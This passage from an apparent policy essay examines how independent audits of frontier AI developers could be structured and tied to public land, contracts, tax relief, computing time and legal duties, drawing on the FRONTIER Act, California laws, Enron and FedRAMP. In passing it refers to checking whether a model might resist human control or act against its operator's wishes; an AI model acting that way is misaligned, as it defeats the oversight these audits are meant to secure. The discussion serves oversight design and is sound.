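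Several features of the trial would be hard to reproduce in AI. A back-checker in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. An AI auditor's finding that a developer followed its release procedure can be checked in much the same way, because a second team can read the same logs. But there is no comparable measurement for checking a finding that a model is unlikely to resist human control, so two competent teams could honestly disagree about it.

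Random assignment is also harder with five developers than with 473 plants. Learning a frontier developer's systems takes months, so a new auditor each year would spend much of the audit catching up. The assigned auditor might lack a necessary skill or have just worked for the developer's main rival. Random assignment also wouldn't stop a developer from offering jobs to the auditor's staff.

Outside assessors of AI companies have also been far more candid so far than the Gujarat auditors were under the old system, as METR's criticisms show. But the AI assessments were voluntary, and no public land or money depended on them. Neither the Gujarat auditors nor their clients had much reason to take the legal audit requirement seriously, and the same could become true of AI audits once passing one is a routine step in a lease application.

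### Enron's auditor and the regulator that followed

Some supporters of private auditing expect reputation to keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* observes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it approved those accounts, so even an auditor with an enormous amount to lose may not be deterred.

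Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below a 15 per cent cap on revenue from one client. But the Houston partners who ran the account had far more at stake in it than the firm did. In late 2001 Enron admitted overstating several years of profits by almost $600 million and went bankrupt. Andersen collapsed the next year after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned.

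Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the lead partner on each account rotate every five years. A member of the audit team must now wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client, or the firm cannot audit that client. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit under government supervision that registers auditors, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Public companies pay most of the levy that funds it.

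Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, which is the central conflict of interest. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in at least one respect. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but poor work is still not rare after two decades of inspections.

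An overseer can itself be compromised. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of them passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that used back-checks would need to keep its lists secret and restrict where its inspectors could work next.

### Remedies and their costs

Assigning auditors is the most direct way to prevent developers from choosing lenient ones. The public body could draw at random from a list of qualified auditors and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as the auditor's ties to a competitor. A term of two or three years would give the auditor time to learn the company's systems. The developer should have no say in whether the term is renewed.

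ARI would have developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. It would also cap how much of an auditor's revenue can come from any one developer, adjusting the cap to the size of the market. A pooled fund prevents a developer from punishing an auditor by paying late or cutting next year's budget, but it does little good if the developer still chooses the auditor.

Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive extends only to losses an insurer would cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues also mention levies on the industry and payments by business customers in high-stakes sectors, but they recommend no particular model and find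 little evidence on any of them. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, further shrink the small pool of people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a developer could still join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. A respectable lead auditor might then sign a report that the former employee in effect wrote. Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer modelled on the PCAOB, able to pay more than the civil service, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The overseer could have a second team repeat some audits with the same access, which is the closest equivalent to a Gujarat back-check.

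### The case for licensed private auditors

Fathom argues that because AI is hard to measure and changes quickly, several firms trying different methods should learn faster than one agency with one method. One firm may notice what another misses, and private firms can hire at market salaries. The government would set the standard and remove firms whose work proves poor. Reps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, built the FRONTIER Act around this idea.

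Private auditors also offer some protection against political interference. If one government office performs every audit, a new president can change the results by replacing the people in charge. With several licensed firms, officials would have to revoke licences to get the same effect, and the bill would require specific findings to do that.

Competition improves audits when the customer wants a better audit, but a developer may only want a quick pass, and auditors would then compete to provide one. Fathom's argument for private auditors does not require developers to choose them. The auditors in Gujarat were private under both systems. If a public body chose among competing firms based on the accuracy of their past work, the firms would compete to be accurate.

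### The case for government examination

ARI argues that "no healthy IVO market exists today", so the government has to do the work itself first. Under its 2026 blueprint, federal teams would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. Private auditors would come in later, one category of risk at a time, as officials certified that enough accredited capacity existed:

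1. In the first phase, the government conducts every examination.
2. In the second, each developer also undergoes an examination by an accredited IVO of its own choice.
3. In the third, the developer picks one IVO and the government assigns another.

A second auditor, whom the developer did not choose, would examine the same evidence as the first, and a marked difference between their reports would trigger a review. The developer could therefore gain little by choosing a lenient auditor. Comparing two reports also costs less than a full system of back-checks, but it fails if both auditors use the same flawed test.

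ARI would let IVOs check whether developers follow their frameworks but would never let them judge whether a framework is adequate, because private firms have no public mandate to do so. The government would also permanently conduct a share of the examinations in every category itself, so that its staff could reproduce a private auditor's work. ARI expects the government to need private help because the number of examinations will grow, not because private firms are better at them.

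The weakest point in this plan is the government's own interest in the outcome. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict them from moving to jobs at developers, which protects them from companies' influence but much less from political superiors who want a project to go ahead. A shortage of skilled staff is another problem, as CAISI's history shows. An understaffed agency could approve developers out of ignorance, and the public might trust its approval more than a private firm's.

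On balance, conditional support would work better if a public body appointed the auditors and made the final judgement, while private specialists collected much of the evidence. This arrangement would keep most of the benefits Fathom expects from competition and need fewer government experts than full federal examination.

### Licensing an IVO under the FRONTIER Act

The bill comes closer to Fathom's model. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, propose its methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. It would also have to say who would do the work and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. Licensed IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources.

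Very large developers would need to hire an IVO within a year of the government licensing the first one able to take on a client. If no firm qualified for a licence, the requirement would never take effect. If only one did, every very large developer would have to hire it, and officials might hesitate to revoke its licence. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

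The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the Act.

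The fourth ground is the most unusual, because an IVO could lose its licence for being wrong, even if it followed its approved methods. It can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

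Officials could revoke an IVO's licence after finding that a model's safeguards were inadequate, even if no one had been hurt. But to reach that finding they would have to assess the model themselves or trust another IVO, so government would still need much of the expertise that private licensing was supposed to supply. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Using this power on a random sample of assessments would give officials a back-check on IVOs' work.

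The bill would let a developer choose its IVO and does not specify who pays. For the separate compliance audit, the developer may pay an auditor of its choice as long as the fee does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary could add conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, but assigning IVOs to developers would probably require an amendment, because the bill directs the developer to "retain" one.

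IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A small non-profit could hardly accept this work if one error might lead to a billion-dollar claim. But immunity removes one deterrent to careless reports, so preventing them would depend more on the threat of revocation. ARI would allow such protection only while government examiners check the same things.

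The bill is not yet law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California and Virginia

States have moved faster, though none of these three laws requires a developer to hire an auditor. (Illinois does, under a separate law.)

| Law | Status | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | State must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, when a ban on unregistered auditors begins |
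| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | State must write the rules for designating and suspending IVOs by 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | State commission must recommend a licensing law, with a bill likely in early 2027 |

The first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) applies to audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must register, describe its methods and keep its records for ten years. Registration is much weaker than a licence because the state does not test the auditor's competence, and the state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules.

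The law forbids auditors to check their own work. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start job talks soon after. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

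Even a registry costs money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the total Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

The second law sets up IVOs in California. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a standing commission with two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a tougher one for best practice. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark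 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

Virginia is still studying the idea. According to the Transparency Coalition, lawmakers told the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how an agency could license IVOs. A federal agency that wanted a licensed auditor in December 2026 would therefore find none in either state. MLex (2026) calls California's laws a first step towards future audit requirements, which seems right.

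### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit's findings go out of date quickly, so some proposals would keep evaluators at the company. ARI wants a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The FRONTIER Act requires "ongoing assessment" and prompt access to staff, records and systems, but an IVO could do the assessment from its own offices.

Evaluators who work in the developer's offices hear about a rushed launch before anyone writes it down, and they can ask an engineer what a strange log entry means. The cost need not be high, since METR's assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. A government that supports a developer should make the evaluators' right to stay on site a condition of that support.

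The main danger with resident evaluators is that they become too familiar with the company's staff. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that the New York Fed's staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. An evaluator who works alongside a safety team for two years may find it hard to write that the team's work is inadequate. The team may also ask the evaluator for help with a safeguard, and the evaluator would then have to judge work that was partly their own. Rotation helps, as at US nuclear plants, where resident inspectors move on after several years. It also makes sense for the resident evaluators to collect evidence and for a separate team that has never worked at the company to write the conclusions.

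### Appointing an auditor for a federal site

The agency that offers the support also has a conflict of interest. In Ohio, the Department of Energy wants the campus built, so it should not choose the auditor, set the audit budget or edit the report. A separate public body could charge the same fee to every developer that would use a federal site, appoint a lead auditor from a qualified list and add government specialists to assess weapons risks. It could then have a second team repeat a randomly chosen part of the audit.

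No federal body has both the legal power and the staff to do all of this today. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need a much larger budget and protection from the officials who promote the projects. In the meantime, the Department could ask CAISI to pick the auditor, and could have the developer pay the fee into an account that neither the developer nor the Department controls. The auditor should send its report to CAISI and the Department at the same time, so that officials who want the project to go ahead are not the only ones who know about a bad result.

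## Tying audits to public land, money, computing power and contracts

The closest precedent for a safety condition on public support is a set of federal lease terms that lasted about six months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, in January 2025. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites where private companies could build data centres capable of training frontier models. Companies would compete for the sites, pay fair market value for the land and own the buildings.

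### The lease terms of January 2025

Each applicant had to describe the training it planned for the site and how it would keep the site secure. The departments would weigh 16 criteria, including the applicant's safety and security measures and whether its management structures would "help ensure sound governance". Winners would then sign leases with ten required terms. Most dealt with matters such as construction dates, clean power, costs and American-made chips, but three concerned the models:

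- Security. The leaseholder had to follow technical standards for protecting property at the site, including model weights. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, would help choose the standards.
- Evaluation. Any company that owned or operated a data centre on the site had to sign an agreement with the institute to facilitate research and evaluations. These would assess the national-security and other significant risks of models that anyone developed, ran or stored there.
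- Recurring assessment. The same companies had to work with the government on regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

The promises companies have announced for the Ohio campus include nothing like this. Even so, the terms fell well short of an independent audit. A company could meet the evaluation term by signing the agreement and cooperating, even if its models did badly in every test, because no term set a pass mark or required it to fix the problems the institute found. The order also didn't specify how much access a company had to give. The recurring assessments were part of a term about using AI for military and intelligence work, so officials might have spent as much time assessing a model's usefulness to them as its risks.

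The terms covered a model that a company had trained elsewhere and only stored at the site, but they placed the duty to cooperate on the data centre's owner or operator. In Ohio that would be SB Energy, which has no right to hand over OpenAI's models, so the lease would also have had to bind the tenant.

The security term was the most useful of the three because standards already existed and an inspector could check whether a company met them, but the order did not name an inspector.

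### What replaced them

President Trump revoked the order, including its evaluation terms, on 23 July 2025, 190 days after it was issued. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), did so in a single sentence. The White House objected in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the Biden order would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of Energy announced its first four sites, including Paducah, the day after the revocation, so developers there never faced the earlier terms.

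The new order, Executive Order 14318, offers federal land, faster permits and financial support. The financial support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy a project's output. A data centre can qualify by needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and its sponsor does not have to let anyone test a model or inspect the security of the model's weights.

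The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place and does not prohibit safety terms, so the Department of Energy could still try to negotiate one. The builder might resist, fearing that an audit clause would give the government enough control over the project to require a full environmental review. Under the order, federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost normally doesn't count as substantial federal control, which helps the project avoid that review.

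Keeping a safety clause separate from contested rules on energy and labour would probably help. The Trump administration set up its own process for testing models in June 2026, so it did not object to testing itself. A clause in a signed lease should also outlast a policy that the next president can revoke.

### Where a condition could attach

Each form of support gives the government a different opportunity to impose a condition, and often a different recipient to impose it on.

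| Support | Usual recipient | Where a condition could attach | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Builder | Choice of bidder; lease terms that also bind tenants | Agency that controls the land |
| Faster permits | Builder or utility | Decision to give a project priority | Permitting agencies |
| Contracts | Developer or reseller | Eligibility to bid; each renewal | Buying agency, or one office for all agencies |
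| Grants and loans | Builder, chipmaker or utility | The award and each later payment | Agency that pays |
| Tax relief | Owner of the equipment | A certificate filed with the tax return | Tax authority, relying on another body's audit |
| Computing time | Researchers and smaller firms | Each allocation | Operator of the machines |
| Early access and official standing | Developers and chosen partners | The official designation | Security agencies |

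Permits are probably the least suitable form of support to tie to audits. An agency decides on an air-pollution permit based on emissions, and would probably need a new law to consider how a data center's tenant trains its models. The president could more easily add a safety requirement to the criteria for giving projects priority treatment.

A government that leases land to a developer can also insist on reading the site's electricity meter. This gives auditors a record of activity there that the developer did not produce. A large unexplained rise in power use would be a reason to ask about undeclared training.

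### Contracts with a safety test

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed making federal contracts depend on a safety review. A developer would have to complete an evaluation before releasing a model and receive a "greenlight". NIST and CAISI would develop the tests, covering at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that the group wanted companies to lose their eligibility if they failed the review.

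The proposal would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI would count affiliated companies together so that a developer could not fall below these thresholds by splitting into smaller companies. It also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, because a later president could easily reverse an executive order.

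The government would run this review and would not need a private auditor, although the group asked the Commerce Department to explore a market for independent checks. The letter also does not specify the penalty if a model failed. Agencies could refuse to buy that model or stop buying anything from the company. The wider ban would be a far larger threat to Google or Microsoft, which also sell the government ordinary software. It would also disrupt many offices that had never used the failed model.

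Agencies can misuse the power to withhold contracts. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, describe how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026 after the company refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official who can label a supplier unsafe during a contract dispute can punish it for having stricter safety rules than the customer wants. ARI suggested that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the company under review. The Pentagon also kept using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement, so the threat to withhold contracts is weaker when an agency cannot easily switch suppliers.

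### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) already requires outside assessment of cloud services sold to the government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares it with other American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care.

A provider's service falls into a low, moderate or high category, depending on how much damage a breach could do, and the requirements rise with the category. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that an independent assessor tests the service and writes a report, and an official at the agency then decides whether to accept the risk. If the provider later stops meeting the requirements, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

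This division would suit AI audits, because the assessor can report a problem without deciding whether the agency can manage without the product. The official who accepts the risk also has to take responsibility for it. But cloud providers usually hire their own assessors, so copying FedRAMP in full would reproduce the conflict of interest that made the old pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable.

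Delay has been FedRAMP's main weakness. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme struggled to handle a growing number of applicants, and that some agencies avoided the delays by using services without authorisation. There are few frontier developers, but they release models often. If five developers each made four important releases a year, and each review cost $1 million, the reviews would cost $20 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget, which Third Way puts at $15 million. Agencies that want the newest model will be tempted to bypass a slow review, so the rules should let them keep using an approved model while they wait.

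### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

For years, the Defense Department let contractors certify for themselves that they were protecting sensitive defence information on their own computers, as a standard clause in its contracts requires. Auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

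The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win work. The department published the final rule in October 2024, more than five years after the audit. If a government waits for proof that self-certification has failed before designing an alternative, developers could release several generations of AI models in the meantime.

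Outside assessment has costs for suppliers as well. Many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers and officials that security rules were a barrier to defence work. They have to pay for system upgrades, training and repeated assessments, often without their own security team, and some give up on defence work. ARI's spending threshold would protect most small AI companies from these costs, though a start-up spending $100 million on one training run could still find an audit far more burdensome than Google would.

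This record is good evidence that independent checks find failures that companies do not report. It is weaker evidence that certification prevents attacks, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. Outside assessors can also certify insecure companies. In the payment-card industry, some scanning tools that assessors relied on missed known flaws, and merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

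A rule that refers to an agency's latest standard suits a long lease only if the agency keeps that standard up to date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority to enforce its security programme for those plants expired in 2023. A 20-year lease should therefore specify which standard applies if the agency stops maintaining its own.

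### An authorisation scheme for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues outline a version of FedRAMP for AI. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would run it under White House budget office policy, so it could start without a new law. A developer would submit a security plan, have an outside assessment, get authorisation for a level of use and then accept monitoring and periodic audits. The scheme deals with security, including the theft and misuse of models, so an agency would need to add tests for whether a model acts against its operator's wishes.

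The researchers rate this scheme "medium" on security, compliance and the burden on industry, and rate a mandatory government standard "high" on the first two. These ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, but the reasoning is sound. If participation is optional, a stricter standard drives more developers away. Some firms already give up classified work because they find the rules too burdensome and do not depend on government contracts.

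Suppose five developers would gain $50 million, $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million a year from federal contracts. Four of them will take part if compliance costs $80 million, but only two will if a better standard raises the cost to $300 million. The government can't tell which standard reduces risk more without knowing how dangerous the nonparticipants are, and it would know least about them.

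### Grants, loans and tax relief

The AI Now Institute has drafted some of the strictest conditions for public money. If a company broke a condition, the government would automatically recover support in proportion to the failure. A company that broke its conditions repeatedly would lose all further support and repay with interest what it had received. A company's own statements would not count as proof of compliance. Officials would check promises about jobs against unemployment insurance wage records and use audited utility bills to check who paid for a grid connection.

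None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models, and the clawback would be hard to apply to it. A company that promises 1,000 jobs and creates 800 could repay a fifth of its grant, but nobody can measure safety well enough to say that a model is a fifth less safe than promised. A safety clawback would work better if it applied to duties that a company has clearly either met or missed, such as letting the auditor in, keeping test logs or fixing a specified flaw by a set date.

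The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories, forbids recipients to do certain research or licensing with "foreign entities of concern". Under the Commerce Department's rule, a breach "may result in recovery of up to the full amount" of the aid. Because "may" leaves the decision to officials, the AI Now Institute would make recovery automatic. An investigator can establish whether a company signed a forbidden agreement much more easily than whether an AI model is safe.

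The same law shows how a company can get around a narrow condition. It barred firms from spending the subsidy on share buybacks, but they could use it for other expenses and spend their own money on buybacks. The defence company BAE Systems won a $35 million award in the middle of a buyback programme worth billions. Similarly, if an audit covered only publicly funded work, an AI developer could move its riskiest training to machines it paid for itself. The condition should therefore cover the whole company. The AI Now Institute would also apply its rules to the parent company and every subsidiary, including companies set up to own a single data centre.

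The government has more chances to act with a loan than with a grant paid all at once, because it can release the loan in stages and withhold the next payment after a bad audit. But the large power loans go to utilities that serve homes and factories as well as AI companies. Stopping payment to Georgia Power because a developer failed an audit would mainly hurt people with no connection to the developer. The utility could instead promise to reserve any new supply for data centres whose tenants have a current audit.

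Tax relief is harder to make conditional on an audit because a company claims it on its return, without applying to an agency first. Congress could require an auditor's certificate, which the tax authority would check without judging the model itself. The relief may also be worth less than it appears. Under a July 2025 law, a company that buys $10 billion of data-centre equipment can deduct the whole cost at once, cutting its federal tax by $2.1 billion. Without the law, it would still deduct the whole cost, but more slowly. If it would otherwise have taken five equal yearly deductions, starting immediately, and discounts later savings at 8 per cent a year, deducting the cost at once is worth about $290 million. A developer would refuse the audit if meeting the standard cost more than that.

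### Public computing power

Computing time is the easiest form of support to make conditional on an audit, because the operator of a public computing system can stop a project at any time without having to recover money or evict a tenant. The operator also keeps its own record of how many chips each user ran and for how long, so an auditor would not have to rely on the developer's figures.

Britain's AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories mainly offer supercomputer time to researchers, start-ups and smaller firms rather than frontier developers. At hundreds of thousands of dollars, an audit could cost more than a small allocation is worth, so a basic security check and a project description would make more sense.

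The case for requiring audits is stronger for the "gigafactories" that the European Commission proposed in 2025, each with about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The Commission could require large users to sign the EU's code of practice and undergo an outside audit before they receive their next allocation. Britain could have its AI Security Institute test any frontier model trained on public machines. If the machines are partly privately funded, the public contract should cover the private share too, or a developer could use that share for work it did not want audited.

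### Early access and official standing

The US government can also help a company by giving it early access to a powerful model, or by letting it say that its own model has been through an official review. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a process that could provide both kinds of help. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026.

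Security agencies use secret tests to measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. If it passes a secret threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems such as power grids. Participation is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

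The designation measures dangerous ability, so a model can receive it whether or not its safeguards are good. A company that advertised a completed review could easily give customers the wrong impression. Thirty days is too short for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. According to Ferren and Nguyen, the White House had considered 90 days but withdrew that draft in May over fears that it would hold American companies back against China. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, the researcher Theo Bearman noted that the testing process had no apparent role for independent evaluators.

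The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported no change in September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the process a de facto licensing system. A further executive order and an accord with industry followed the framework, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

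De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations have access to restricted models, but the government has published no rules on who is eligible. She adds that developers have no clear way to appeal against a decision, and that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

Groups that rarely agree, from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They object that a framework shared only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones.

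The test questions have to stay hidden from developers. But a developer that cannot find out what standard applies cannot estimate the cost of meeting it, so the offer of support gives it little reason to improve. De Mooy points to export controls, under which governments have published technical limits while keeping their own testing methods secret. An audit condition could work the same way, with a public standard, public deadlines and secret test questions.

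The NSA also helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold, falls below it or is "undetermined", with the NSA keeping the final decision. The group suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, two to five times CAISI's entire budget. The centres would not be fully independent of the NSA, because they depend on defence funding and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but they would have much less reason to please the developers.

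Audits of the trusted partners should examine how well they protect the model, since every additional user adds a chance that it leaks. A rural hospital could benefit from a powerful tool for finding security flaws and still fail such an audit. In that case, the government might do better to let a secure contractor run the model for the hospital.

### Whether the largest developers need the help

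The objection that large developers don't need public support is strongest for money. NVIDIA's guarantee for OpenAI's lease in Ohio could be about four times as large as the Energy Department's loan package for the two southern utilities. In the tax example, the relief is about 3 per cent of the equipment's price. Land on its own may be worth even less to a developer, because a tenant that pays fair market rent receives no subsidy.

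Federal purchasing could be much larger. Ferren and Nguyen report that the Pentagon is seeking nearly $30 billion for its own AI infrastructure, about 2,000 times CAISI's budget. Much of that would go to builders and chipmakers, and Congress may approve less. Still, a developer that lost this work could also lose influence over how a major customer uses AI, which may matter more to it than the immediate profit.

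A federal site can also save time. Suppose a developer has bought $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years, but has nowhere to plug them in. A year of waiting wastes about $2 billion of their value. If a federal site with an existing power connection let the developer start a year earlier, the developer might agree to an audit that it would never accept in return for cheaper rent. Officials should therefore attach audit conditions mainly to sites and services that private companies can't quickly copy.

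Governments could make several benefits depend on the same audit. Suppose a developer would gain $290 million from tax relief, $400 million from contracts and $2 billion from a faster power connection. If meeting the standard costs $500 million, neither the tax relief nor the contracts alone would persuade it to comply, but the three benefits together are worth almost $2.7 billion. A shared audit would also spare the developer from answering the same questions for several agencies. But officials would find it harder to fail a company if one bad result cut off every benefit.

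Such conditions would still have the most influence over developers with the fewest alternatives, such as start-ups that need public computing time, and these may not be the most dangerous developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework under Order 14409 is voluntary in name only. De Mooy lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order among the government's actions last summer. If the argument is right, the government already has strong influence over the largest developers, but that influence comes from the power to stop them, which a grant or lease does not provide.

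For years the American electricity industry relied on a voluntary scheme, run by an industry body, to keep the grid reliable and secure, even though one careless utility could endanger the others. According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies did not fully follow the standards, and the body itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, including the power to penalise companies that did not comply.

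## Tying audits to legal duties and legal protection

Congress made grid standards compulsory after some utilities neglected the voluntary ones. Lawmakers could similarly require AI audits and punish developers that refuse. They could also encourage developers to volunteer by giving those that pass protection from some lawsuits. Neither approach depends on a developer wanting public land or money.

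### Required audits in Illinois and Congress

California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires an annual outside audit. But if ARI is right that no law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, a company with a weak framework has little to fear from that audit.

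The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would ask more of the biggest companies. It sorts developers by their finances over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies together:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

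A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a research company that spent $8 billion on training and sold nothing would fall into neither group. It would still have to report serious incidents, but nobody would audit it.

Large developers would hire an outside auditor each year to report whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks, list material deviations, and assess internal controls. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. It would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives is inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. An agency relying on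 these audits would need the unredacted copy.

The IVO assessing a very large developer would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether they were enough. If the IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. This partly solves the problem of audit conclusions that expire.

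The penalties are less even than the duties:

| What the developer does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Operates without a current registration | $10,000 a day |
| Breaks its own framework or skips the compliance audit | $1 million per violation per day |
| Refuses an IVO access, or fails to respond to its report | $1 million per violation per day |
| Has precautions that the IVO finds inadequate | None specified |
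| Violates an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison if wilful |

A single violation that lasted a year could cost a company $365 million. That would be a significant penalty for a company at the bottom of the very large group, equal to about 11 per cent of its average annual spending on AI.

The fourth row shows the bill's biggest weakness as a safety mandate. A developer must hire an assessor, open its records and respond to the findings, but the bill sets no fine for being unsafe. The Under Secretary's regulations could change this, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The bill also punishes a developer for misrepresenting its planned fixes. But a developer that honestly said it would do very little might owe no fine unless the danger became an emergency.

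### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so a hesitant assessor could take weeks to decide without breaking the rule.

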